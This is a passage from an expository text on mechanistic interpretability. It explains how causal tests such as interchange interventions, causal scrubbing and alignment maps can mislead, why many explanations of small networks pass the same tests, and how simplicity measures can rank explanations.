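Neuron 1 of the XOR network represents "a or b" according to A and "a and not b" according to B. We can test this by running the network on (0, 0) but giving neuron 1 the activation it has on (1, 1). Under A, "a or b" becomes true while "a and b" stays false, so the output should be 1. Under B, "a and not b" is false on both inputs, so the change has no effect and the output should be 0. In the network, neuron 1 goes to 1 and neuron 2 stays at 0. The output neuron's total is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the output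 is 1, as A predicts.

There are 16 combinations of base and source. Each cell below gives the network's output first and B's prediction second.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A predicts all 16 outputs correctly, and B predicts 10 (62.5%). In four of the trials, the base and the source are the same input, so the patch changes nothing and any explanation that gives the right outputs without a patch will pass. On the other 12, B is right six times, the rate expected from random guessing. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the trials the explanation could have failed.

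The measure also compares only final outputs. If a model gives the same answer to every input, no patch changes its output, so the measure can't detect invented steps in an explanation as long as they lead to that answer. Patching one variable at a time can also miss errors. If a network computes the same thing three times and takes the majority result, no single patch can change the answer, so the test may not detect that an explanation misdescribes one of the copies. Newer versions of the test patch several variables at once, each from its own source input.

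### Distributed alignment search

In the XOR network, each variable has its own neuron. This is rare in trained networks, which tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on the matching-pairs task found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the explanation's variables. The researchers found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

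A rotation replaces the neurons' activations with weighted sums of them. In a layer of two neurons, a 45-degree rotation gives two new coordinates, the sum and the difference of the old ones, up to scale. A researcher can patch the sum and leave the difference unchanged, then undo the rotation and run the rest of the model.

*Distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the procedure. The researcher decides in advance how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the rotation to minimise

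−Σ log p(yₙ | bₙ, patch from sₙ),

where yₙ is the output that the explanation predicts for trial n and p is the probability the patched model gives it. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the optimiser never used.

This method tests an explanation using the most favourable locations it can find for the explanation's variables. A low score means that the search found no good location among the rotations it could try. A high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a location named in advance, because the search chose the rotation to produce the same outputs that the score measures.

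### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test called *causal scrubbing* in 2022. It makes only those swaps that should not harm the model's performance if the hypothesis is true, whereas interchange interventions make changes and check that the output changes as predicted.

- If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, the test gives that part its activation from a randomly chosen input.
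- If the hypothesis assigns a variable to a part, the test gives that part its activation from a random input on which the variable has the same value.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, with separate draws for the different routes by which information reaches the output. A single run can therefore mix activations from many inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

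loss recovered = 100% × (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

L_model is the average loss, or error, of the untouched model, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer correspond to the model's outputs.

For the XOR network, count each wrong answer as a loss of 1. The untouched network has a loss of 0, and shuffling raises it to 0.5. Under A, we can swap neuron 1's activations only between inputs that agree on "a or b". Those activations are identical, as are the ones we can swap at neuron 2, so A scores 100%. Under B, we can swap neuron 1's activations among (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), because all three inputs make "a and not b" false. Those activations are 0, 1 and 1. At neuron 2, we can swap among (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose activations are 0, 0 and 1. Averaged over all the draws, the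 scrubbed network gets 7 in 18 answers wrong, a loss of 0.39, so B scores 22%.

A low score is evidence against a hypothesis because it means that swapping activations the hypothesis treats as equivalent damaged the model's output. A high score shows only that the permitted swaps did little damage, and a hypothesis can score high by permitting hardly any swaps. Suppose someone claims that each neuron in the XOR network holds the complete pair (a, b). Then no two inputs are interchangeable, so the test makes no swaps and the claim scores 100%. But the claim is false, because neuron 1 has the same activation on (0, 1) and (1, 0).

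Averaging also hides some errors. Swaps that improve some answers can cancel out swaps that worsen others, and the score can exceed 100%. The designers preferred averages because testing every output individually would require a hypothesis to explain the model's noise as well.

### Single steps and chains of steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods usually test an explanation against the model's final output and never directly check whether the intermediate values agree. They borrow a remedy from program analysis. Besides the alignment maps αᵢ, which turn activations into symbols, they use maps γᵢ, which turn symbols back into activations. With both, one can replace a step of the model with the explanation's version and run the result.

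Let Fᵢ stand for the first i steps of the model together, Rᵢ for its remaining steps, and Gᵢ for the first i steps of the explanation. The four main axioms require the following equations to hold for each i:

- *Component equivalence*: αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x))). One step of the explanation, given the model's actual state, yields the model's next state.
- *Prefix equivalence*: αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = Gᵢ(α₀(x)). The explanation, run from the input, reaches the model's state after i steps.
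- *Component replaceability*: M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x))))). The model's output survives when the explanation's version replaces one step.
- *Prefix replaceability*: M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Gᵢ(α₀(x)))). The output survives when the explanation replaces the first i steps.

The axioms don't have to hold on every input. An explanation satisfies an axiom with error rate ε if the axiom's equation holds with probability at least 1 − ε for an input x drawn from the chosen distribution. The fraction of failures on a test set gives an estimate of ε. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε, so their figures are slightly pessimistic.

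Testing each step separately is not enough, because small errors can accumulate. If an explanation has a hundred steps and each fails on a different 1% of inputs, every step is 99% accurate but the whole chain fails on every input. According to a well-known explanation, a network that adds numbers modulo 113 turns the numbers into sines and cosines and combines those. The original evidence for this explanation covered only single steps. Palumbo and colleagues added tests of the whole chain, and the explanation passed.

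Chains can also be too strict. Suppose a model simulates a double pendulum, where tiny differences grow until they dominate the motion. An explanation that describes the same simulation with slightly coarser rounding would be almost perfect at each step but very inaccurate after a few thousand. It seems wrong to reject it as an account of the mechanism. When an explanation passes the single-step checks but fails the chain, a researcher still has to find out why.

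### An explanation that wins on outputs and loses on steps

The main test case for the axioms was a small Transformer that determines whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The model classifies 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

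According to the explanation, the model's first block of layers sorts the formula into clauses. The 34 hidden neurons that matter in the second block then test the 32 possible assignments. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two versions of the middle step. In the simpler version, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if the formula is true under any of them. This is easy to read, but in the model some assignments *lower* a neuron's activation. The other version therefore describes each neuron by a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that can express any combination of assignments. The error rates for the middle step were:

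| Test | Lists of assignments | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron states differ from the model's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Model's answer changes after the replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe what the neurons compute better than the lists do. The lists are simpler and slightly better at predicting outputs, so someone who compared only outputs would choose them, but they misdescribe the hidden layer on far more formulas. The standard for the hidden layer is demanding, since a prediction counts as correct only if it gets all 34 neurons right.

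The figures also depend on what counts as equal. For the first block, the explanation's clauses matched the model's on every test formula if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. If order matters, the error rate rises to 85%. Ignoring order is reasonable here because order has little influence on the later layers. In the modular addition network, one intermediate step matches perfectly if two states count as equal whenever they have the same effects later on. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the estimated error rate was 100%.

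Researchers must also choose what value to write when they replace a step. A neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds 0.5, but the replacement writes a 2 for every active neuron. Without that exaggeration, inserting the decision trees changes about a quarter of the model's answers. Researchers comparing two explanations should therefore use the same standard of equality and the same rule for writing values back for both, and should choose the standard and the rule before seeing the scores.

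An explanation can also score higher by including a network's mistakes. Suppose a network for the matching-pairs task treats one particular pair of different objects as a match. An explanation that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the version without the exception may still explain more, partly because it lets us describe the case as an error. Their suggestion is in tension with the requirement that an explanation reproduce a network's mistakes, and it is essentially an argument for simplicity.

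### Alignment maps that do the computing

All these tests depend on the alignment map, and an elaborate enough map can make a bad explanation look good. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) raised the same problem about physical objects in general. They argued that, on a naive account of what it takes to carry out a computation, almost any object carries out almost any computation if its states are labelled suitably.

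Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A circuit for the matching-pairs task computes D₁, which is true if the first pair matches. It also computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects and outputs it. The explanation being tested is that the circuit checks each pair separately, but no part of the circuit checks the second pair on its own.

However, an alignment map can define "the second pair matches" as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", which gives the correct value on every input. This definition also passes patching tests. If a researcher changes the supposed variable and uses the map to convert the result back into D₁ and D₂, the circuit outputs exactly what the explanation predicts. The explanation therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though the map was defined by working backwards from the answer.

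Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen for any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, which is true of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order.
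- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map gives the algorithm a perfect score. Roughly, each layer still contains the whole input, so an unrestricted map can itself recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

The result doesn't apply to the XOR network, which breaks the second assumption. Its hidden neurons have the same values, 1 and 0, on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). B's variable "a and not b" is false on the first input and true on the second, so no map from the hidden layer can produce it, however complicated. Large networks seldom discard information in this way.

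Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be found in practice, since the theorem shows only that one exists. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a neural network that can also run in reverse. On the matching-pairs task, this method reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. They then applied it to Pythia language models, using the task of picking the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy on a 410-million-parameter model was close to 100% at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The algorithm could also be fitted to the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

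One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the same experiment, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope. But evidence is growing that networks store some information in non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They find the linear results more believable but admit they can't formally justify that preference.

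Geiger and colleagues reply that an unrestricted map isn't a mistake but explains the network poorly. Such a map gives full control over the network on the inputs it covers, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But the map explains the network only if it also carries over to inputs that nobody used to find it. They compare this to a child who has learned to match pairs of shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the variable we took to represent sameness stood for something narrower.

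An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. Their near-perfect scores came from testing on new sentences of the same kind. Testing on a different kind of input can therefore expose an overly flexible map that the usual test on held-out input pairs would miss. Huang and colleagues' successful predictions under changed inputs, which used linear maps, also support the reply.

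A researcher who wants to choose between two explanations should use the same class of maps for both and test both on a new kind of input. Running the procedure on an untrained copy of the network is also useful. If an explanation does as well there as on the trained network, its score is not evidence about what the network learned.

### Patches that open unused pathways

A patch can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in a 2023 paper on patching directions in a layer, such as the sum of two neurons.

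A network with three neurons is enough to show the effect. It takes a number x and outputs the value of neuron 3 plus twice the value of neuron 2.

- Neuron 1 copies x, but nothing reads it.
- Neuron 2 is 0 on every input.
- Neuron 3 copies x.

Normally, then, the output is x and comes entirely from neuron 3. Someone might still claim that the sum of neurons 1 and 2, which also equals x on every input, holds the value that determines the output. To test this, we can run the network on x = 1 and patch in the sum from x = 5, leaving the difference between the two neurons at 1. Neuron 1 becomes 3, neuron 2 becomes 2, and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The patch changes the output as the claim predicts for every pair of inputs, even though neuron 1 has no influence on the output and neuron 2 is never active without the patch. Patching either neuron by itself would not change the output.

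Makelov and colleagues regarded such results as unfaithful because the patch draws on activity that later layers do not read. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this is not in itself a fault, because a network may store something along a direction that later layers read only in part (as summarised in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For example, suppose two neurons both copy x and the output reads only the second. Their sum is still a fair description of where the network stores x. Patching the sum from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 sets both neurons to 5, so the output is 5.

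Wu and colleagues are right that unread activity alone doesn't prove an illusion, but the two examples differ in another way. With two copies of x, the network produces the patched activations by itself when x is 5, whereas the patch in the three-neuron network creates the combination 3, 2, 1, which no input produces. In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues studied patches that, like this one, push a model into states it doesn't normally reach. They separated harmless cases from those in which the unusual state activates a hidden pathway.

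Checking for unusual states may still not be enough. *Parasite Features* describes illusions built from two directions that are both active when the model runs normally. One direction in a layer separates the inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction controls the output. An alignment map combines them, so patching the property changes the output. The paper calls the result a *parasite feature* and proves that a linear map can always create one if the two directions exist and the inputs with and without the property form tight enough groups along the separating direction.

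The paper first creates a parasite on purpose. It trains an alignment map as if English verbs agreed with the subject's gender, with singular verbs after men and plural verbs after women. In the language model Pythia-1B, patching the subject's gender through this map strongly shifts the model towards "is" or "are". This explanation is too obviously false to mislead anyone.

Their second case is more worrying because it involves an explanation that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a pupil carries a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, may also have a variable for the carry. If so, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a more general linear map on just two coordinates succeeded, and its patches changed the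 answers as predicted.

Removing those two coordinates from the model altogether lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. The same method could also use the supposed carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

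The small drop is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing coordinates. The model may also still have a carry variable, perhaps in non-linear form. But the result does show that high accuracy under patching, even with a nearly minimal linear map, didn't establish this particular carry variable.

Another check in the paper is to move the model's state around within the two coordinates and record the output at each point. For a feature the model really uses, such as the subject's number when it predicts a verb, each input already lies in the region that produces its output. In the two parasitic cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other.

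### Stand-ins that reach the answer another way

When researchers replace part of a network with a simpler trained substitute, agreement between the two can mislead in much the same way. For example, Olah's transcoder handles one input with a single memorised unit, and it would pass a replacement test on that input because the output stays the same.

The lists of assignments in the satisfiability model are a milder example of the same mismatch, in a network that nobody built to show it. Palumbo and colleagues could detect it because their equivalence tests compare the hidden values directly. This works when each value in the explanation has a counterpart in the model. A transcoder's units are meant to replace a layer's neurons, not to match them one by one, so the obvious place to compare values is the layer's output. The memorised answer is correct there, so the comparison would not reveal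 the mismatch.

Later work suggests that the problem may be wider. Sparse autoencoders are a related tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active units. *Parasite Features* speculates that they could merge a direction that separates inputs and one that steers outputs into a single unit, but it doesn't test this.

In Olah's example, a small change to the input would show whether the network computes absolute values or has memorised the answer. The memorised input starts with three 1s. Raising the first to 1.1 would change only the first output of a network that computes absolute values. A unit that memorised the input has a single activation that scales its whole answer, so if it responds to the change at all, it changes all three outputs together, unless other units correct for it.

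## Why several explanations can pass the same tests

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, *identifiability* in interpretability means that exactly one explanation satisfies a given set of tests. Researchers often write as if this were the case, for example when they speak of "the circuit" for a task. In February 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check the possible explanations one by one and count how many passed.

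A mechanistic explanation consists of a circuit and the algorithm it implements. Several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit may fit several algorithms.

### Going through every candidate

Méloux and colleagues tested both the bottom-up and the top-down strategy, each with its own standard for a perfect result.

- *Circuit first* (bottom-up). The researcher finds a circuit, then interprets it. A circuit is perfect if its output never differs from the model's. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in the circuit, and the gates have to agree with the neurons' activations.
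- *Algorithm first* (top-down). The researcher proposes an algorithm, then locates its variables. A mapping from variables to neurons is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

In a large model both searches rely on shortcuts, so someone who finds one explanation can't tell how many others would have passed. Méloux and colleagues needed few shortcuts for their main example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own. For each perfect circuit, they went through the neurons layer by layer, tried every way of dividing a neuron's activations into "true" and "false", and listed the gates that fitted. In the algorithm-first search they tried only two algorithms but looked for the variables in every group of neurons.

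| Search | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with 535.8 interpretations each on average (45,543 in total) |
| Algorithm first, two algorithms | 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each algorithm |

"Minimal" means that nested mappings count only once. The first total is an undercount because the search allowed each gate to occupy only one neuron. Méloux and colleagues consider most of these explanations incompatible with one another.

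### What the surviving explanations disagree about

The total of 45,543 is larger than the number of different ideas about how the network works. Méloux and colleagues list some of the surviving explanations for another XOR network of the same size, which shows where the large numbers come from.

This network has 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of the circuits has 24 interpretations. In all 24, one first-layer neuron represents "not both inputs are 1" and the other represents "neither input is 1". Twelve interpretations assign these roles to the two neurons one way round, and the other twelve reverse them.

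The published cut-off points between "true" and "false" explain the disagreement. Both neurons have their highest activation when neither input is 1, a lower one when one input is 1, and their lowest when both are. A neuron represents "not both" if the cut-off is between the lower two levels, and "neither" if it is between the upper two. Each description is accurate but incomplete, and they seem to compete only because the search allowed variables with two values, when a variable with three would cover both.

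Other duplicates arise because some combinations of gate outputs never occur. This is the case for the variants of A and B that differ only in their last step. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so two gates in the next layer fit equally well if they differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false.

For the same network, Méloux and colleagues also tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth and found a perfect mapping for only four. All four use "a and b" and "a or b", or their negations, as explanation A does, and none uses explanation B's steps, "a and not b" and "b and not a". Two of the four, "a or b, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which neuron values are labeled "true" and which "false".

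The tests rejected 52 of the 56 algorithms, and the remaining four are closely related. They still differ on location, since "a or b" can be assigned to either of two neurons. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, which is fair if each is supposed to give the only place where the network holds that value. The counts show that the tests fail to single out one explanation, but the counts are a poor guide to how many substantially different mechanisms pass.

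### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained on various logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. (These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing.) No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

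Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations per circuit grew so much that the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

A network that has to do several things at once has less spare capacity, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. This gives some hope that fewer explanations will fit language models, which perform a very large number of tasks. But language models are also much wider, and in these experiments wider networks had more explanations. We can't determine from such small networks which effect would be stronger in a language model.

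The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. The whole network is too large to search exhaustively, so Méloux and colleagues searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer onwards, using the activations that real images produce there. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is good evidence that the problem persists with more realistic inputs, but weaker evidence that it persists in larger networks, because the part they searched is as small as the XOR networks.

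### Two copies of one bit

Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, and neither did testing the smaller XOR network on distant inputs. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, gives an example of the problem. A network receives one bit, x, and copies it into two neurons, P and Q. The output is "P or Q", which always equals x. Removing either P or Q alone leaves the output unchanged. Three circuits therefore reproduce the network's behaviour: P alone, Q alone, and both together.

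Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, P alone and Q alone. Swapping P and Q would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Worse, preferring small circuits rules out the circuit containing both P and Q, which is the only one that describes the whole network.

Intervening on the neurons distinguishes the explanations. When x is 0 and P is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but "Q alone" predicts 0 because it leaves P out. Forcing Q to 1 refutes "P alone" in the same way, and only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result.

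Philosophers call this *overdetermination*: several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where many explanations fit because there is too little evidence about what goes on inside. The main remedy for overdetermination is to vary the interventions more, while the main remedy for underspecification is to limit which explanations are allowed. If at least one allowed explanation is exactly right, further tests can only shrink the set of explanations with a perfect score. It is hard to know which tests to add, though. In the example we knew about both copies in advance, but a large network may have a backup pathway that operates only on some inputs.

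For this reason, the paper treats identifiability as a property of a *task* and a network together. A task consists of a collection of questions about the model, a set of allowed explanations and a measure of error, D. The score of an explanation e is its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest L. The network with two copies fails this condition if we ask only about outputs, but meets it if we also ask what happens when someone sets P or Q.

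### Several circuits in language models

Nobody can examine every possible explanation of a language model, but there are narrower ways to find out whether the toy results also hold for language models. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues gives part of the answer for the algorithm-first strategy. It shows that when alignment maps are unrestricted, almost any algorithm that solves the task can get a perfect score.

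*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should answer "D". The task stayed the same, and only how common the words were in the training data varied. An automatic method removed every connection that made little difference to the output, leaving 75 circuits in all.

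The circuits differed a lot, even when the words were equally common. In the largest model, two such circuits shared fewer than 40% of their combined connections. But these differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections the method selected for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range. Patching activations between frequency ranges also indicated that the circuits were interchangeable.

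To check whether these tests could find a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. This time the same analysis detected the difference.

Non-uniqueness therefore occurs in real language models, at least in the choice of connections, but the algorithms need not differ. The result comes from a narrow copying task and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, so it may not be typical. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers whether its own alternative circuits might also share an algorithm, and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable. A researcher with two circuits has to test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they compete.

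*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines small groups of neurons in three language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, here Simba. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one.

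Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tried them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

Two groups of neurons that can each change an answer may be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons, rather than two separate mechanisms. Yavuz also found that the effects of individual neurons roughly add up, so if the model only slightly prefers Scar, many different small groups will have enough combined effect to make it prefer Simba. The groups compete as explanations only if someone presents one of them as the whole mechanism.

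### The case for one ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that all this work has a single target. They call it the *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

Their argument adapts one that Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories successfully predict things nobody had observed before. This would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong, so they are probably close to the truth, and the things they describe probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this "no miracles" argument twice:

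1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions on new data. This would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond to anything in the world. So the network contains a real explanation for researchers to find.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it refers to pass causal tests. This would be a miracle if it were far from the ur-explanation. So it is probably close.

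They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and also unique.

The first step supports the claim that there is something to find, but not that there is only one such thing. That needs a further premise, such as that a network performs one definite computation on each input, so a complete account of that computation must be unique. This is true of a list of every calculation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such a list almost useless as an explanation. Researchers who simplify have to decide what to leave out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, purposes and desired precision. This is consistent with a single ur-explanation only if the various accounts are all simplifications of the same thing.

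The second step, that a false explanation's success would be a miracle, holds only if false explanations rarely succeed. But in the toy networks, thousands of incompatible explanations passed the tests. A researcher who searches through enough candidates should expect some wrong ones to pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that their condition is stricter because it covers every layer of the network, whereas a perfect circuit may leave out most of the neurons. Putnam's argument also relies on *new* predictions, and Méloux and colleagues tested their explanations only on the XOR task itself. This is a good reply, and it makes the second step a reasonable argument that an explanation which has survived hard tests is roughly right, but other explanations might survive the same tests.

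### The case against

Méloux and colleagues doubt that a unique explanation is achievable. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental outcomes. They also cite results showing that many questions about a network's internal structure are extremely hard to answer computationally.

Neither point is conclusive. Physicists can usually translate one formulation into the other, so these may be two wordings of one theory. And a unique explanation can exist even if it is hard to find. The more modest claim, that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, has much better support. It also matters to people who believe in one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues.

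### Do we need only one?

Pragmatists reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate. They note that Wu and colleagues used a version of it in the dispute over patches that open unused pathways, arguing that their method remained useful for prediction and control.

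The network with two copies shows a problem with this position. Suppose someone believes the explanation "P alone" and wants the network to output 0 when x is 1. They set P to 0, but the output stays at 1 because Q still holds a copy. Their explanation matched every output of the unmodified network but failed when they used it to control the network. An explanation can similarly make wrong predictions on new inputs, as with the counting and nesting rules for brackets.

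Pragmatists therefore have to choose between surviving explanations whenever the explanations imply different results for something they intend to do. When the implied results are the same, as with two names for the same three-level neuron, the choice makes no practical difference. But someone may adopt an explanation to make sense of a model's ordinary behaviour and later use it to predict what the model will do on unusual inputs, where the surviving explanations may imply different results.

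*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and still considers identifiability essential. It holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes, but that once researchers have fixed the task, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. If several tie, it recommends reporting all of them with statistical measures of uncertainty. For the network with two copies, a researcher who compared only outputs would report that either copy is enough to produce the behaviour and leave open whether the network uses one or both.

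## Simplicity as a reason to prefer an explanation

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers usually prefer the simplest. This is a good rule only if they agree on how to measure simplicity and have some reason to think that simpler explanations are more often right.

### Three measures that can disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of parts, the description length in bits in some fixed language, and the length of the shortest program, also called Kolmogorov complexity.

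Suppose a network receives 20 bits and outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. One explanation is that it uses a single lookup table with an answer for every possible input. Another is that it takes the XOR of two of the bits, then the XOR of that result and a third bit, and so on through all 20 in some haphazard order.

| Measure | Lookup table | Chain of XORs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 1 | 19 |
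| Description length | 1,048,576 bits | 228 bits |
| Shortest program | a short loop | a short loop and about 60 more bits |

The table has 2²⁰ entries of one bit each, so listing it takes 2²⁰ bits. The chain has 19 steps, and each step specifies two earlier values at 6 bits apiece, so describing it takes 19 × 12 = 228 bits. A program doesn't have to list the table, because a loop can compute each entry. A program for the chain also has to store the order of the bits, which takes about 60 bits. The table is therefore simpler when measured by number of parts, much less simple by description length, and probably slightly simpler by shortest program.

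Counting parts is crude because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a very complicated object and a very simple one each count as one. The shortest program has a different drawback: no algorithm can find its length in general, so in practice people can only give upper limits. Description length is easy to compute once someone has fixed the language, and most of the scores below use it. (One can also measure how much work it takes to prove something about the model with the explanation's help.)

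### Few active units or few bits?

The choice of simplicity measure has practical consequences for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of units called *features*, and each active feature adds its own fixed list of numbers to the reconstruction. Researchers usually judge the autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activations and by how few features it uses at once, which measures simplicity by counting parts.

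Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For each activation, the message has to state which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

DL = L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

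Using fewer features at once usually requires a larger dictionary, so lowering L₀ raises log₂ D. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing one layer of GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Description | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per word or word fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

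The raw activations need no bits to state which features are active, because all of them are. Sparsity favours the last row, which amounts to memorising every text, while description length favours the autoencoder. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies two terms that its own formula adds. The autoencoder wins either way.)

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the autoencoder loses some information and the other two lose none. The figures also exclude the dictionary itself, which Ayonrinde and colleagues neglect because the sender transmits it only once, however many activations follow. Leaving it out is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 features but strongly favors one that covers every possible text.

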